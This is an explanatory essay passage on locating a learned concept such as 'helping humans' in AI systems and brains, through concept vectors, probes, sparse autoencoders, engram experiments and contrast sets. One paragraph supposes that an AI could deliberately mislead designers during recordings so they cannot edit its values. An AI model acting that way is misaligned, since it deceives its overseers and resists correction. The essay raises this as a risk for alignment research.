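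The model's writing habits also end up in the vector. Sofroniew and colleagues printed five of the stories written for "nervous", and in two of them a character wipes sweaty palms on their jeans. In two of the five for "surprised", a character's jaw goes slack. Forbidding the emotion word may make this worse, since the model then has to convey the emotion through outward signs. Averaging over 1,200 stories per emotion removes one-off details but not recurring clichés. The clean-up with neutral text won't remove them either if nobody in that text has sweaty palms, so the vector for "nervous" may partly represent sweaty palms.

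In stories about helping, the cliché would probably be the thank-you at the end, which would mix gratitude into the vector.

Checking that each story shows the emotion on its label doesn't catch other details that keep turning up with that emotion. Hollowell read 300 of his stories and judged that 298 clearly showed the right emotion, though he was the only judge. A story about a nervous man with sweaty palms would pass this check, even if most of the stories about nervousness mentioned sweaty palms. The designers should also count these recurring details and ask for some stories without them.

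A different model could write the examples. Hollowell had Claude write them to keep the comparison with Claude fair, so his vectors show how Gemma represents emotion as Claude writes it. Designers who do this lose part of the benefit, because the stories reflect the other model's idea of helping. But van der Ben and colleagues' results suggest that a better writer can bring out distinctions that a model has but doesn't put into its own stories. It would make sense to use stories from both models, and to distrust any part of the vector that appears with only one author.

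### A system that never stops running

It is easy to know when to measure a language model's activations, because text comes in separate tokens and the model does nothing between them. Lindsey could record the activations for every word at the same token, a colon. A brain-like AGI would take in a continuous stream of sights and sounds, and its thoughts would start and stop at irregular times. Nobody has tried to evoke a concept in such a system, so what follows is inferred from its design.

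Suppose the designers play ten-second clips in which one person helps another. In each clip, the system represents helping, as (0, 0, 3), for one second. Then somebody says thank you, and the system represents gratitude, as (0, 3, 0), for four seconds. Averaged over the clip, the activations are (0, 1.2, 0.3), which is mostly gratitude.

A system built to predict may represent the help before it happens, when the neighbour first steps towards the shopping bag, so recording only the moment when the bag changes hands could miss it. It would be safer for the designers to line up many clips at the handover, compute the difference from the baseline for each fraction of a second, and see when a difference appears. This would at least separate the thanks from the help in clips where they come at different times.

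Earlier thoughts might also linger in a brain-like AGI, so a clip about a house fire might still affect the activations during the next clip, about a borrowed ladder. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion vectors mostly followed the emotion relevant to the text at hand and didn't track anyone's lasting mood. They point out that a transformer can look up earlier tokens when needed, while a brain maintains a state through continuing activity. The designers of a brain-like AGI would therefore have to shuffle the clips and leave gaps between them. Unlike neuroscientists, they could also save a copy of the system, switch off its learning and replay the same moment with a different clip.

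A harder problem is that the system may not think about the concept the designers have chosen. If it watches somebody lend a ladder, it might think about the ladder or its own battery rather than about helping. If the designers asked it afterwards what happened, its answer would show that it had followed the story, but not when it had thought about helping, or whether it had done so only because of the question. The designers could offer a reward for thinking about helping. In Lindsey's experiment the offer was only a sentence in the prompt, whereas a real reward would raise the valence of whatever the system was thinking about at the time, and that might well not be helping.

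A system could also mislead the designers on purpose, if it understood what the recordings were for and didn't want anyone to edit its values. It could describe acts of helping while thinking about something else. Lindsey's models did a weak version of this when they represented aquariums while writing about a painting. This is another reason to look for the concept early, as Byrnes's plan requires.

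Finally, the recipe assumes that the concept is represented in roughly the same way each time. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions? (2026)* objects that the consistent patterns found in Claude fit poorly with research on people, in whom the neural signature of an emotion varies. If a brain-like AGI represented helping as (0, 0, 3) on some occasions and (3, 0, 0) on others, the average would be (1.5, 0, 1.5), with a cosine similarity of only 0.71 to either. A concept used to recognise what other people are doing may vary less than an emotion, which involves the whole body.

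## What has evoking concepts shown in human and animal brains?

So far, brains are the only systems in which researchers have found a learned concept by evoking it and then changed its valence. The concepts were concrete, such as actresses, boxes and snakes. Still, the experiments show how well evoking works in a system that takes in continuous sights and sounds, and what happens when researchers change the valence of a pattern found this way.

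### The Jennifer Aniston cell

Before operating on people with severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes implant electrodes deep in the brain for a week or more to find out where the seizures start. Fine wires on the electrodes can also pick up the firing of single neurons. For *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from neurons in the hippocampus and nearby areas in eight of these patients while they looked at pictures.

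In the first of two rounds, the researchers showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, some chosen after an interview with the patient. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time, in shuffled order. The researchers quickly worked out which pictures had made a neuron fire. In the second round, they showed three to eight different views of the people and things in those pictures, to see whether the neuron responded to the person or thing, or only to one photograph. The patients only had to press a key to indicate whether they had seen a human face, so this was passive exposure, like Byrnes's videos.

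In one patient, a neuron in the hippocampus responded to all seven pictures showing Jennifer Aniston by herself, and hardly at all to the other 80 pictures. It was almost silent beforehand and fired about five times within 0.3 seconds when she appeared. In another patient, a neuron responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name. Her face and her written name have no visual features in common, so the neuron must have been responding to something more abstract.

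The wires picked up 993 units, each either one neuron or a few that the researchers couldn't tell apart. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, 51 responded consistently to different views of the same person or thing, and only eight responded both to pictures of a person or thing and to its written name.

The neurons responded according to what the patient believed. One patient thought pictures of the Baha'i Temple showed the Sydney Opera House, and a unit in that patient's hippocampus responded to both buildings and to the words "Sydney Opera". Similarly, if an AI mistakes flattery for help, its pattern for helping will be active while it watches flattery. Designers who label their clips by what really happens will then average together clips that the AI has classified differently.

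The neurons also responded to associated people and things. *A theory of the brain* lists one neuron for both the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower, and another for both a spider and a snake. The Aniston neuron responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, even when Aniston wasn't in the picture, according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*. It didn't respond to Aniston standing next to Brad Pitt. The neuron may represent something about the series, or seeing Kudrow may have made the patient think of Aniston. If designers raised the valence of such a neuron, they would probably raise Kudrow's valence along with Aniston's.

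There may be many more associations that nobody has tested. If a patient knows 10,000 people and things and a neuron responds to only one of them, a set of 94 pictures would include that one less than 1% of the time. But of the 343 units that were clearly single neurons, 64 (nearly one in five) responded to at least one picture. For that to happen by chance, each neuron would have to respond to about 20 of the 10,000. The true number may be lower because the researchers chose pictures the patients were likely to know, but Quian Quiroga and colleagues also concluded that each cell probably represents more than one thing.

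### Thinking of one picture while looking at two

Cerf and colleagues (2010), in *On-line, voluntary control of human temporal lobe neurons*, tested whether patients could activate neurons in their temporal lobes by thinking. They showed 12 patients 110 familiar images and chose four for each patient that made different neurons fire. Then they overlaid two of the four, each half faded, and asked the patient to bring out one of them. For ten seconds, a computer compared how fast the neurons for the two images fired. If the neuron for Marilyn Monroe fired faster, for example, her picture became clearer and the other fainter.

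The patients made the chosen picture fully visible in more than two thirds of trials, as Abbott reported in *'Marilyn Monroe' neuron aids mind control*. Some concentrated on the chosen picture and others on removing the competing one, and both strategies worked. In most successful trials, the neuron for the chosen picture fired more and the neuron for the competing picture fired less. Firing didn't change in the neurons for the two pictures not on the screen, so general alertness can't explain the result.

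This is good evidence that the neurons represent something the patients can think about, because the researchers found them by showing pictures and then activated them by asking for a thought. However, without feedback on the screen, the patients succeeded less than a third of the time. Feedback may have helped them learn what to do, but it also made the chosen picture easier to see, and seeing it would make its neuron fire more. Some of the success may therefore have come from looking rather than thinking.

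### Does the face area represent faces?

Recording single neurons requires surgery, so most studies of human brains use functional MRI, which measures changes in blood flow in small cubes of tissue called voxels. Each voxel contains many neurons. Because brains differ in layout, researchers often begin with a functional localizer, in which they show the person examples from one category and from others, subtract the average responses, and mark the voxels where the difference is large. Then they test how those voxels respond to something new. The concept vectors in the last section were found with the same subtraction.

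The best-known region found this way is the fusiform face area, which Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues named in 1997. It responds more to faces than to houses, chairs or cars. Kanwisher argues that it is specialised for faces. Isabel Gauthier and Michael Tarr argue that it represents expertise in telling similar objects apart, whatever the objects are. Most people have this expertise with faces, which they see every day and can tell apart by the hundreds, but not with chairs. Comparing responses to faces and chairs therefore can't settle the question.

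Researchers on Gauthier's side have tried to separate the two by studying experts on birds and cars, and by training people to recognise Greebles, a set of similar computer-generated figures. *Interaction between perceptual and cognitive processing well acknowledged in perceptual expertise research* lists several such studies in which expertise was associated with a stronger response in the face area. But Greebles look somewhat like faces, so a region specialised for faces might respond to them too. *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles* (2023) is about this problem.

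Other evidence is also open to dispute. An early argument for expertise was that dog experts have unusual trouble recognising upside-down dogs, much as everyone does with upside-down faces, but *Beyond perceptual expertise* cites a failure to replicate this. In macaques, single neurons in a face region respond more to faces than to other objects, which supports Kanwisher's case, though macaques are presumably experts at faces too. More recently, *Sound-encoded faces activate the left fusiform face area in the early blind* found a response in that area in people who had learned to recognise faces converted into sound. They had trained equally on houses and other shapes, so training alone shouldn't explain the stronger response to faces.

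Researchers largely agree that some brain regions are full of neurons that respond more strongly to faces than to other things. According to *Toward a unified model of face and object recognition*, they disagree about how and why those neurons came to do so. They were still arguing in 2023, 26 years after Kanwisher named the fusiform face area. The question may never have a clear answer if the area developed in brains for which faces and expertise always occurred together, since one pattern could then represent both.

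Designers looking for "helping humans" could run into the same problem. If an AI had seen a thousand times more helping than quarrelling, subtracting its activity during quarrels from its activity during helping might give them a pattern for familiar situations. They would find that pattern in every copy of the system, as researchers find the face area in nearly everyone, and still be wrong about what it represented. To tell helping from familiarity, they would need to test the pattern on unfamiliar kinds of help and on very familiar situations that involve no help.

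### Giving a mouse's memory a new value

Mouse experiments come closest to what Byrnes proposes. Neurons that have recently been active switch on a gene called c-fos. Researchers can alter mice so that neurons that switch on c-fos also produce a light-sensitive protein, unless the mouse's food contains the antibiotic doxycycline. They take the drug out of the food while they want active neurons to be tagged with the protein, then put it back to stop the tagging. Afterward, they can make the tagged neurons fire by shining blue light into the brain.

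In 2012, Liu, Ramirez and colleagues, in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, tagged neurons in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, while mice got electric shocks in a box. When the researchers later used light to activate the tagged neurons in a different box, the mice froze, a sign of fear. Mice that had a similar share of neurons tagged but got no shocks didn't freeze. Other researchers have repeated the effect, for example in *Dietary polyphenols enhance optogenetic recall of fear memory in hippocampal dentate gyrus*.

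Redondo, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Bidirectional switch of the valence associated with a hippocampal contextual memory engram*, then changed the emotional value of such a memory. (An engram is the physical trace of a memory.) They tagged neurons in male mice during shocks, in either the dentate gyrus or the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in fear and reward. Two days later they put each mouse in a chamber where entering one end turned on the light, and the mice avoided that end. After another two days they turned on the light for 12 minutes while each male was with two females. They then tested whether the light now attracted the males.

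The switch happened if the tagged neurons were in the dentate gyrus (16 mice) but not if they were in the amygdala (19 mice). It also worked in reverse: mice whose dentate gyrus neurons were tagged during a pleasant meeting with a female, and who were then shocked while the light was on, came to avoid the light. Control mice that got the light without the new experience didn't switch. The key differences between groups were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, though one only narrowly.

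The change also carried over to the real place. Redondo and colleagues returned mice to the box where they had been shocked, which the mice hadn't entered since. Those whose dentate gyrus memory had been paired with females froze less than before and spent more of their remaining time sniffing. Designers would want an edit to "helping humans" to carry over in the same way, so that the new value affects how the system responds to real cases of helping as well as to the artificial activation.

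The brain tissue suggested how this worked. Before the switch, activating the tagged dentate gyrus neurons tended to reactivate the amygdala neurons tagged in the same experience. This tendency was weaker after the switch, although about as many amygdala neurons were active in total. Redondo and colleagues concluded that the memory had become connected to different amygdala neurons, and that each amygdala neuron is wired for either fear or reward.

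This fits Byrnes's split between world model and value function, as does a more recent review, *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (2026). The review describes recordings from another part of the hippocampus in which sugar and female urine, both attractive to the mice, activated separate groups of neurons. Those groups stayed the same when researchers reversed the value of a stimulus. The split may be incomplete, though. Shpokayte, McKissick and colleagues (2022) reported in *Hippocampal cells segregate positive and negative engrams* that positive and negative memories use separate cells in the hippocampus itself. But two experiences of opposite value also differ in content, so separate cells alone don't show that the hippocampus represents value.

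Redondo and colleagues activated the pattern during a good or bad experience and let ordinary learning attach a value to it, whereas Byrnes's plan would write the value in directly. Designers of a brain-like AGI could use Redondo's method instead, but they would risk rewarding the wrong thought.

The tag is also crude. The mice ate food without doxycycline for two days before the shocks, so the tagged neurons could include some that had been active for unrelated reasons. Even a perfectly timed tag would mark neurons for the box's almond-like scent, its walls and the shocks. The experiment shows that the tagged group as a whole can carry a new value, but not which part of the experience each neuron represents.

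### Rewarding a pattern in a person's brain

In decoded neurofeedback, researchers try something similar in people, using only a scanner. They train a decoder, which is a probe for brain scans, to recognise the pattern of voxels that goes with a picture, for example. They then tell the person to change their brain activity "somehow", and pay them more the closer it gets to the target pattern. People learn by trial and error to produce the pattern without knowing what it stands for.

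*Current Status of Neurofeedback for Post-traumatic Stress Disorder* describes how Koizumi and colleagues used this neurofeedback method to reduce fear that people had learned in the laboratory. Participants learned to fear two visual stimuli, then spent three daily sessions earning rewards for producing the brain pattern for one of them. Their bodily fear response to that stimulus weakened. However, training the decoder required showing the target picture many times. For someone with a snake phobia, seeing so many pictures of snakes would be close to the unpleasant treatment that neurofeedback is supposed to avoid.

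In *Towards an unconscious neural reinforcement intervention for common fears*, Taschereau-Dumouchel, Cortese and colleagues (2018) instead inferred the participant's snake pattern from other people's brain responses. Their method, hyperalignment, matches the responses of different brains to the same pictures. Suppose another person's brain produces (1, 0) for cats, (0, 1) for chairs and (3, 1) for snakes, while the participant's produces (0, 1) for cats and (1, 0) for chairs. The participant's numbers are in the opposite order, so their pattern for snakes should be (1, 3). The real method combines data from many people and uses far more voxels.

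Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues reported that the training reduced participants' physiological fear responses to the animal. This suggests that researchers can sometimes find a usable concept in one brain without evoking it there. AI designers might similarly locate a concept in one model and translate it into another, which could help if evoking it in the second model were risky. But translating between brains assumes that snakes are related to cats and chairs in the same way in both brains, and someone terrified of snakes may represent them differently.

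It's also less clear than in the mice that the concept acquired a new value. The procedure resembles exposure therapy, so fear might have faded because the pattern kept occurring without anything bad happening, and the money might have made little difference. Participants were also paid according to the decoder's score, so they may have learned to produce some other pattern that the decoder misclassified as a snake. They couldn't have reported this error, because they didn't know that snakes were the target.

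The 2018 participants were not phobia patients, but the team planned to test such patients next, according to Medical Xpress' *Toward an unconscious neural reinforcement intervention for common fears* (2018). In *A double-blind trial of decoded neurofeedback intervention for specific phobias*, Cushing, Lau and colleagues designed that test around people with at least two animal phobias, using one animal as the target and another as a control. The control is useful because general relaxation should weaken both fears, while a change specific to the target animal should weaken only the fear of that animal.

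### From one box to many acts of helping

A researcher can tag the memory of a box during one visit, but a pattern for helping would have to recur across many different events. The closest evidence from engrams is a July 2026 preprint by Julian, Kaminsky and colleagues, *Hippocampal engrams configure prefrontal context representations to guide flexible decisions*. They trained mice to follow different rules in different contexts. When they reactivated the neurons tagged in one context, the mice applied that context's rule rather than making a particular movement. So reactivating a tagged pattern can bring back something more general than a single response, though the rule was still tied to a place.

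To look for the concept of helping, researchers could tag the neurons active during two different acts of helping and check whether the two groups overlap more than chance predicts. If each act tagged 5% of neurons at random, 0.25% would be in both groups (0.05 × 0.05). Researchers would also have to compare helping with other friendly behaviour, since any extra overlap might only reflect being with others.

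The hippocampus may be a poor place to look for a general concept. If it uses separate neurons for sugar and female urine, it may also use separate neurons for lending a ladder and dressing a wound. The general concept, if there is one, might be in the cortex, which these experiments mostly didn't cover. Designers of a brain-like AGI could record every unit at once, so they wouldn't have to guess which region to record.

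## What do labelled examples and trained probes add?

The decoder that scored people's snake patterns was a probe. To build one for "helping humans", designers would show the system many situations, record its activations, and have people label each situation as helping or not. A difference in means also needs sorted examples, but it uses only the average of each group, while a probe also learns from how the examples vary around those averages. This usually makes the probe better at recognising the concept, but its weights may be a poor guide to which direction represents it.

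### From activations to a probability

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · a + b))

Here a is the vector of activations, w contains one weight for each unit, and b is a constant that sets the threshold. The toy probe from the first section has weights (1, 0, 2), and its threshold of 5 makes b equal to −5. The nurse sentence gets 10 − 5 = 5, which the formula converts to a probability of 0.993. The drizzle sentence gets −5, which gives a probability of 0.007.

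The probe learns its weights from the labels. Let y be 1 for an example of helping and 0 for anything else. After each example, the training algorithm adjusts the weights:

change in w = η × (y − p) × a

where η is a small number that sets the size of the steps. If an untrained probe gives the nurse sentence a probability of 0.3, then y − p is 0.7 and the weights move towards the nurse sentence's activations. Once the probability reaches 0.993, they hardly move. These steps reduce a loss called cross-entropy, which is −log p for examples of helping and −log(1 − p) for the others, so confident mistakes cost the most. The model under study doesn't change at all.

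### An assessor for every word in the dictionary

Byrnes's Thought Assessors would be probes built into a brain-like AGI, though they needn't be linear. He thinks the brain has similar components, which learn to trigger reactions such as salivation in response to thoughts. An AGI's programmers could choose what its assessors score, such as "this plan involves me being helpful" or "this plan will lead to a better solar panel". They would then combine the scores, with limits so that a very high score on something else couldn't make up for terrible scores on honesty and harm.

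To train the assessors, Byrnes suggests having the AGI watch YouTube videos that people have labelled second by second to mark when each assessor should be active. When the AGI is ready to work, the designers turn off the videos and freeze the assessors by setting their error signals to zero. In the formula above, this means setting y − p to zero, so the weights stop changing.

He also suggests training about 30,000 more assessors, one for each word in the dictionary. These wouldn't affect what the AGI does, but programmers could read them while testing it. He hopes they would add only about 1% to the computation required, but he doesn't know. They could help check the helping assessor. If it always rose and fell with the assessor for "thanks", for example, the designers would have reason to suspect that it had learned gratitude.

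Frozen assessors can become inaccurate because the AGI's world model keeps learning. Their weights stay the same while the units they apply to gradually come to represent other things. Byrnes worries that a frozen assessor could end up responding to something random, and he thinks the AGI may have to go back to the labelled videos from time to time. Researchers who probe language models usually work on a finished model, which doesn't change, so their results provide little evidence of how long a frozen assessor would stay accurate.

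An assessor can also link to several concepts at once. Byrnes expected an assessor trained on human flourishing to link most strongly to that concept, if the world model contained it, and more weakly to happiness, love and wisdom. An AGI rewarded according to that assessor would value all of them to some extent.

### The best detector can point the wrong way

Suppose one unit in a network measures how crowded a scene is. Another unit rises by 1 when somebody helps, but it also responds to crowds. If scenes with and without helping are equally crowded on average, the mean activations of the two groups differ by (1, 0), with the helping unit listed first. Suppose also that, within each group, both units have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.8.

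The crowd unit alone carries no information about helping, but a classifier can still use it. When both units are high, the scene is probably just crowded, so the classifier should discount the first unit. If the variation follows a bell curve, the best linear weights are

w ∝ Σ⁻¹ Δμ ∝ (1, −0.8)

where Δμ is the difference in means and Σ is the covariance matrix, which has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1) here. The gap between the groups' average scores is still 1, but the standard deviation within each group falls from 1 to 0.6. A random helping scene now outscores a random scene without helping 88% of the time, up from 76%. Researchers call this percentage the AUROC, and 50% is chance. Yet the cosine between (1, −0.8) and the true difference, (1, 0), is only 1/√1.64, or about 0.78.

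In 2014 Stefan Haufe and colleagues described this problem in brain imaging and proposed multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix to fix it. In the example, that turns (1, −0.8) into (0.36, 0), which points in the right direction. Neuroscientists still use this conversion. For example, *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* treats the classifier's weights as a "backward" model, which works from the data to the label, and the converted weights as a "forward" model of how the data arise.

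### From TCAV to differences in means

For years, researchers who wanted a vector for a concept they had chosen used a classifier's weights. Been Kim and colleagues made this popular with TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). A user interested in stripes would collect photos of striped things and some random photos, then train a linear classifier to tell apart the network's activations on the two sets. The concept vector was the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary.

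TCAV then measures whether moving the activations slightly along this vector would raise the network's score for some answer. The result is the share of examples for which the score would rise, so about 0.5 means that the concept has little influence. But if the vector is inaccurate, TCAV can attribute influence to the wrong concept. Suppose a network's output depends only on how empty a scene is, so it falls as the crowd unit rises. Moving along (1, 0) doesn't change the output, but moving along (1, −0.8) raises it, so TCAV would wrongly indicate that the output depends on helping.

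Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, checked this on image networks by adding concepts to the images, such as a timestamp on some pictures of skin cancer or extra brightness in some X-rays of hands. Because they had each picture with and without the concept, they knew how the concept changed the activations. In every convolutional layer of one network, on all three of their datasets, the classifier's weights separated the groups better but pointed further from the true direction. They proposed using the pattern that best explains the activations given the labels, which for yes-or-no labels is the difference in means. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) likewise warns that a classifier's weights tend to pick up noise and unrelated features.

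Language models show a similar split. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between the best classifier and the difference in means:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where I is the identity matrix and λ controls how much the direction ignores the variation within each group. In the crowd example, λ = 0 gives (1, −0.8), λ = 1 gives (1, −0.4) and λ = 10 gives roughly (1, −0.07). They used directions for truthfulness and for positive sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. For a fair comparison of steering, they pushed along each direction just hard enough to cause the same amount of change in the model's predictions on unrelated text.

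The best detectors had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. The directions that steered best were closer to the difference in means. For truthfulness, the best detector shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the difference in means did. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the difference in means, and some directions between the two steered better than either. That advantage shrank or vanished when detection and steering used the same texts.

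Sadeghi and Becker calculated their detectors from the formula, and training a logistic probe can produce a different direction when there are fewer examples than units. Trained probes may also be less stable. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained each probe five times, leaving out a different part of the data each time, and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine between their weights was 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in another, compared with 0.99 for the difference in means.

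Detection also transferred between models better than steering did. Sadeghi and Becker translated directions from one model to another with a linear map fitted on neutral text, much as hyperalignment translated the snake pattern between brains. The translated detectors kept 81–91% of the target model's above-chance performance, while the translated differences in means kept 44–93% of their steering effect. So designers who locate "helping humans" in one model may find it easier to recognise the concept in another model than to activate it there.

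### Attaching value to a direction

To monitor whether a system is thinking about helping, designers should generally use a probe. To attach value to helping, the right direction depends on the method. If they copied the mouse experiment, activating the pattern and rewarding the system while it was active, the difference in means would be better. Adding the probe's direction, (1, −0.8), would make the system represent helping in an unusually empty place, so some of the value would attach to emptiness.

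Writing the direction into the value function, as Byrnes's plan requires, would make the value function itself a probe. With the direction (1, 0), a crowded scene in which nobody helps, at (1.6, 2), would get a valence of 1.6, while an ordinary act of helping, at (1, 0), would get only 1. With (1, −0.8), the crowded scene correctly gets 0. But the system would look for thoughts with a high valence, such as (0, −2), which gets 1.6 although it involves no helping. Scenes like this almost never appeared among the examples without helping, so the probe's accuracy on those examples doesn't rule the problem out.

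In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained a model's output to stop depending on a concept, which is roughly the reverse of attaching value. In one experiment, every waterbird in the training pictures had a water background and every landbird a land background, and the network had to learn to ignore the background. The difference in means worked better than the trained probes they tried. They argue that the difference in means gives the right direction when the concept always changes the activations in the same way and other factors are controlled. The matched examples in the next section are meant to provide that control.

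### Features without names

Sparse autoencoders find directions without any labels. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of active features, chosen from a much larger set, often many thousands. Its encoder works out how active each feature is, and its decoder adds up the features' directions to rebuild the activations. Training minimises

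loss = (error in the rebuilt activations)² + λ × (number of active features)

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) describe the result in *Steering LLMs?* as a set of linear probes without known labels. They take a feature's direction from the decoder rather than the encoder because an encoder, like any classifier, may include weights that only cancel noise.

The features still need explaining, usually by a language model that reads texts on which a feature is active and writes a description. If no description mentions helping, the designers can't tell whether the model lacks the concept, the autoencoder failed to find it, or a description is wrong. But they might also find a distinction that nobody had thought to label.

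*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. For each concept, the supervised methods had 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without. The table shows average scores for detection (AUROC) and steering. For steering, another language model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

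| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The probe detected concepts as well as the difference in means did but steered less than half as well. Choosing the autoencoder's features with labelled examples closed most of their gap in detection, so much of the detection problem was finding or naming the right feature, but it didn't improve steering. The score for counting words shows that a classifier can do well on this test without representing meaning at all. "Helping humans" is an abstract idea, and Wu and colleagues note that their list of concepts came from automatic descriptions of features,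 which tend to concern particular words and miss more abstract ideas.

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the benchmark was unfair to sparse autoencoders. They matched features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the best 50 pairs from each of several forums. On some forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, had in *AxBench*, though still not as well as a prompt. But their method keeps whichever tags happen to have a good feature, so it doesn't help designers who need a particular concept, such as "helping humans", if no feature fits it.

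Steering comparisons can also depend on where researchers read the activations. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) extracted vectors for 512 concepts at different tokens near the end of a prompt. Vectors from one formatting token steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 75% of fears, such as a fear of marriage, and 73% of moods. Vectors from two tokens later worked for 10% of fears and 99% of moods. The choice of token also mattered for probes and differences in means, so a method may look bad because researchers read the activations at the wrong token.

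### Who decides what counts as helping?

A probe learns to detect "helping" only from the examples given that label. In *AxBench*, GPT-4o mini, a language model from OpenAI, wrote every training example that contained a concept, while the Gemma model under study wrote the ones that didn't. A probe could have learned partly to recognise GPT-4o mini's style. The test also included difficult examples that GPT-4o mini wrote without the concept, so style alone can't explain the high scores.

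People will disagree about some cases. Suppose Ana does Ben's homework for him, and three out of five labellers call it helping. If the designers use the majority label, they train the probe to treat this as a clear case of helping. If they use 0.6 as the label, cross-entropy is lowest when the probe also outputs 0.6. That output estimates the fraction of people who would call it helping, not how strongly the AI represents helping. The other two labellers may also have had a different concept in mind, in which help has to be good for the person in the long run. The designers could train a separate probe on each person's labels and see whether the directions differ.

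Graded labels can also come from the model. Davarmanesh and colleagues replaced yes-or-no labels with a measure of how strongly a token attended to the instruction that evoked the concept. These labels account for prompts on which the instruction had little effect. Together with better choices of tokens and layers, they made it possible to steer Llama towards about 95% of the concepts. But attention only indicates that the model drew on the instruction, so it can't determine whether a borderline case, such as doing someone's homework, counts as helping.

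Occasional random labelling mistakes do little harm. If labellers mislabel a random 10% of the examples in two equal groups, the difference in means gets 20% shorter on average but still points the same way. Consistent mistakes are worse. Jørgensen and Hansen suspect that people who tag posts rarely add an irrelevant tag but often leave out a secondary topic, such as Europe in a post about applying for a PhD. Someone labelling videos might mark a firefighter's rescue as helping but ignore a bystander holding the door, and the probe would then learn to detect helping only when it is the main event.

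Correct labels can also pick out the wrong concept. Sadeghi and Becker built a direction for "unknown" by labelling a question as unknown if none of a model's six answers was right. The models had declined to answer in 68–92% of those cases, depending on the model. The direction therefore mostly separated questions the model would decline from ones it would get right.

A probe can also exaggerate a consistent labelling mistake. Suppose helping gives activations of (0, 0, 3), flattery gives (0, 3, 0) and everything else gives (0, 0, 0), and labellers always mark flattery as helping. If a fifth of the examples labelled "helping" are really flattery, the difference in means is (0, 0.6, 2.4), which has a cosine of 0.97 with true helping. A probe that separates the labelled groups by the widest possible margin gives equal weight to the last two units, because it has to classify flattery as helping.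 The probe's direction has a cosine of only 0.71 with true helping, and a system that valued the probe's output would value flattery as much as help. Testing the probe on new examples wouldn't reveal the mistake if the same people labelled them.

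## How do contrast sets separate a concept from what accompanies it?

A difference in means picks up everything that is more common in one group of examples than in the other, intended or not. A contrast set is meant to isolate the concept by pairing examples that have it with examples that lack it but are otherwise alike.

### What a difference in means contains

Say that helping adds a vector h to the model's activations, that a smile adds a vector s, and that the two simply add up. Smiles appear in 90% of the researchers' examples of helping and in 20% of their other examples. Apart from what the two groups share, the averages are then h + 0.9 s and 0.2 s, and subtracting one from the other gives

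(h + 0.9 s) − 0.2 s = h + 0.7 s

If h and s are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between this result and h is 1/√(1 + 0.7²), or about 0.82. Collecting more examples with the same smile rates doesn't help, because the gap stays at 0.7.

With several correlates, the difference in means is

d = h + (p₁ − q₁) c₁ + (p₂ − q₂) c₂ + …

where c₁ is the vector for the first correlate, p₁ is how often it appears in examples of helping, and q₁ is how often it appears in the others. Small gaps add up. Five perpendicular correlates with gaps of only 0.4 each bring the cosine down to about 0.75.

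The researchers can remove the smile component by adding scenes of people smiling without helping until smiles are equally common in both groups. The gap is then zero, so s drops out without anyone having to work out what it is. But this only removes correlates the researchers thought of. If thank-yous appear in 80% of the helping scenes and 10% of the others, 0.7 of the thank-you vector remains in the result. Adding scenes can also introduce a new correlate. If most of the extra smiling people are salespeople, selling becomes more common in the second group, and the vector points partly away from selling.

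Matched pairs remove some of the correlates that nobody listed. If the researchers film one scene twice, with the same kitchen and people, and change only whether Ana helps Ben, then whatever the two versions share cancels. Anything that changes along with the help remains. For example, Ben is more likely to say thank you if Ana has helped him. Balancing can also fail if activations don't simply add up. A network might represent a grateful smile differently from a polite one, so equal numbers of smiles would still leave a trace of gratitude.

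### A contrast set for helping humans

The designers also have to choose what to contrast helping with. In a toy network with five units, one is active when Ana is trying to do Ben good, one when Ben ends up better off, one when he is pleased, one when Ana does as he says, and one when the scene looks like help to a bystander. In the helping story, Ben asks Ana to carry his shopping upstairs, and she does it for his sake while the neighbours watch. All five units are active, so the activations are (1, 1, 1, 1, 1).

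| Opposite | What happens instead | Activations | Helping minus the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasing | Ana tells Ben how strong he looks, and he struggles upstairs alone, delighted | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 1, 1) |
| Obeying | Ben tells Ana to leave the bag out in the rain, she does, and his bread gets soaked | (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1, 0, 1) |
| Appearing to help | Ana picks up the bag and drops it once the neighbours have gone | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) |
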